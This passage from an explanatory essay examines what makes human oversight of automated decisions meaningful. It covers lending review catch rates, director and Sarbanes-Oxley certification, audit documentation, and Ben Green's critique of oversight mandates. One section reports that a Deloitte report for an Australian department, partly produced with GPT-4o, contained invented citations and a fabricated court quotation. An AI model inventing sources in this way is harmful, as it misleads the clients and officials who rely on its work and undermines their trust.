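The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) as amended, also requires anyone judging this to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

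According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO's position is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An older summary, Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), adds that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

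California's privacy regulator has a similar test in its rules on automated decisions, which cover hiring and dismissal as well as lending. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets that standard, the decision counts as automated. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

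A lender can learn more about whether human review is meaningful by planting cases with known errors than by counting how often reviewers overrule the system. Suppose its model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and makes none of her own will reverse 30 refusals, or 3%. A colleague who reverses 30 refusals at random has the same rate but can expect to correct only one or two errors. A very low rate can be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the model is usually right.

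The reviewer's time is easier to check. If she has seven hours for 200 refusals, she has about two minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm an applicant's income, but probably not to investigate why the model treats it as unreliable.

### The people who sign

Some rules require a named person to take responsibility for a figure, however it was produced. In the UK, directors may approve a company's annual accounts only if they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view, and one director must sign the balance sheet on the board's behalf. Private companies must keep the underlying accounting records for three years and public companies for six.

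The American version is stricter. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must each certify that they have reviewed every annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to 20 years in prison. Management must also keep evidence to support its yearly assessment of the controls over financial reporting. Under these rules, an agent can prepare the numbers and the chief executive doesn't have to read its SQL, but the officers need grounds for believing that the controls would catch a serious mistake.

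The auditor has separate duties. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, amended its rules on technology-assisted analysis in 2024. The changes apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so they cover the accounts for 2026. Auditors who use software to pick out unusual transactions must investigate those transactions and determine whether any of them indicate a misstatement or a weak control. They must also evaluate whether electronic information that the company received from outside is reliable, since the company may, for example, have altered a customer's payment file before passing it on.

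The audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and the firm must keep it for seven years. An agent's trace could form part of that file but couldn't serve as the reviewer's entry.

Bank supervisors have relied more on guidance than on required signatures. SR 11-7, the American guidance of 2011, called for banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which means criticism by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and can get the model changed. Such challenge depends, according to the guidance, on incentives, competence and influence. The guidance also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. Supervisors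 revise such guidance, so the 2011 wording may not be current.

British official statistics have a safeguard against political pressure in addition to the AQuA Book's rules on approval. The 2022 edition of the Code of Practice for Statistics gives a department's most senior statistician sole authority over methods and over the content and timing of releases. An AI agent could draft a release, but neither the agent nor a minister could decide to publish it.

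### The invented references in a Deloitte report

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined the rules and software that the department used to penalise jobseekers automatically. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

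A corrected version published in October 2025 disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The firm and the department maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

That defence may be true of the recommendations, but it leaves a problem with the evidence. Rudge observed that in places several real references had replaced a single false one, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't rested on any particular source. A replacement citation can show that support exists, but not that the writers had consulted it.

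The mistake was also easy to find. A junior employee could have searched for each title, and a lawyer could have looked up the judgment. Either nobody assigned to check did so, or the errors got through anyway. Deloitte, as the contractor, answered for them with its money and reputation, and the refund didn't depend on any special law about AI. The department also published the report, and its own check beforehand should have been another chance to catch the errors.

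### A dashboard, a credit score and an audited figure

None of these rules requires a human to sign off on a sales dashboard showing orders by month and region. The Commission's examples place customer segmentation and tests of how prices affect behaviour outside the credit-scoring category. Keeping the query and the definition of "active" is still good practice, because the shop will want to reproduce the number, but it isn't an oversight duty.

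This could change if the director adds a page that uses AI to rank her sales staff by individual performance, because the system could then fall within the employment category. From December 2027, she would need trained overseers for any system covering staff in the EU and would have to keep its logs for six months. She would also have to tell those staff and their representatives before using it. The agent that builds the ranking might not distinguish it from any other chart.

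Suppose the shop starts offering credit to customers in Ireland and buys credit scores from an agency. If the shop refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the agency's score is probably a decision under Article 22, so the agency needs one of the three exceptions and must be able to explain the score. The shop should record which version of the score it used, what else the reviewer saw, whether she could approve the customer despite the score, and what she decided. From December 2027, the AI Act adds duties for both companies. Its exemption for narrow tasks is unlikely to apply because credit scoring involves profiling people.

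For customers in Britain, the shop could let the model refuse applications without a reviewer if it offered the safeguards and had a lawful basis for using the data. A customer who objects would still be entitled to human intervention, so the shop needs someone available who can change the result.

Suppose an agent calculates the shop's annual revenue. An accountant can check the total against bank receipts and the refunds table, but the directors approve the accounts. If a faulty join has inflated revenue, they can't excuse the error by saying that the agent didn't report one. The auditor also needs her own evidence. She could recalculate revenue from the order records or test the controls over the agent's code, and she has to document which she did.

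### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms. His first objection is that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. The findings on reviewers mostly support him, since reviewers often miss around half of the errors.

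His second objection is that a policy promising human oversight lets an agency defend a system it should never have bought. When something goes wrong, the policy also lets the agency and the vendor blame the caseworker who approved the output, although she didn't choose the system and may have had little chance of noticing the fault. This objection would matter even if reviewers were somewhat better.

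In the example of the lender's 1,000 refusals, the reviewer reverses 30 of the 50 wrongful ones. The other 20 remain, but the lender can truthfully claim that a person checked every case. A better model that made only 15 wrongful refusals would have treated more applicants fairly without a reviewer. A rule that requires only that a person be present gives the lender no reason to look for that model.

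Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that particular decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve the agency's case.

Defenders of human oversight reply that Green's evidence mostly counts against badly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power to affect the system and its results, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A tired employee who has two minutes per case and a manager who dislikes reversals fails several of these. A named reviewer with training, enough time and the power to overrule the system might do much better. Article 26 already requires competence, training,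 authority and support, so the law partly reflects this view.

The reply is convincing about what oversight needs, but it doesn't show that meeting those needs is enough. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the competence, and wrong AI suggestions still made them much less accurate. A reviewer who has the authority to overrule a score is unlikely to use it if they believe the score. The only way to know whether a particular reviewer catches enough mistakes is to measure it on the job, and none of the articles above sets a minimum catch rate.

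Green's argument is also weaker for some duties than for others. Signing the accounts gives a director a reason to pay for controls that detect errors, and gives investors and courts someone to pursue if those controls were a sham. This can work even if the director would never find a bad join, because the signature isn't meant to detect errors itself. A caseworker usually can't change the model, the budget or the number of cases she handles, so requiring her approval doesn't lead to better controls in the same way. If her employer wants her to answer for the results, it has to give her some say over these things.
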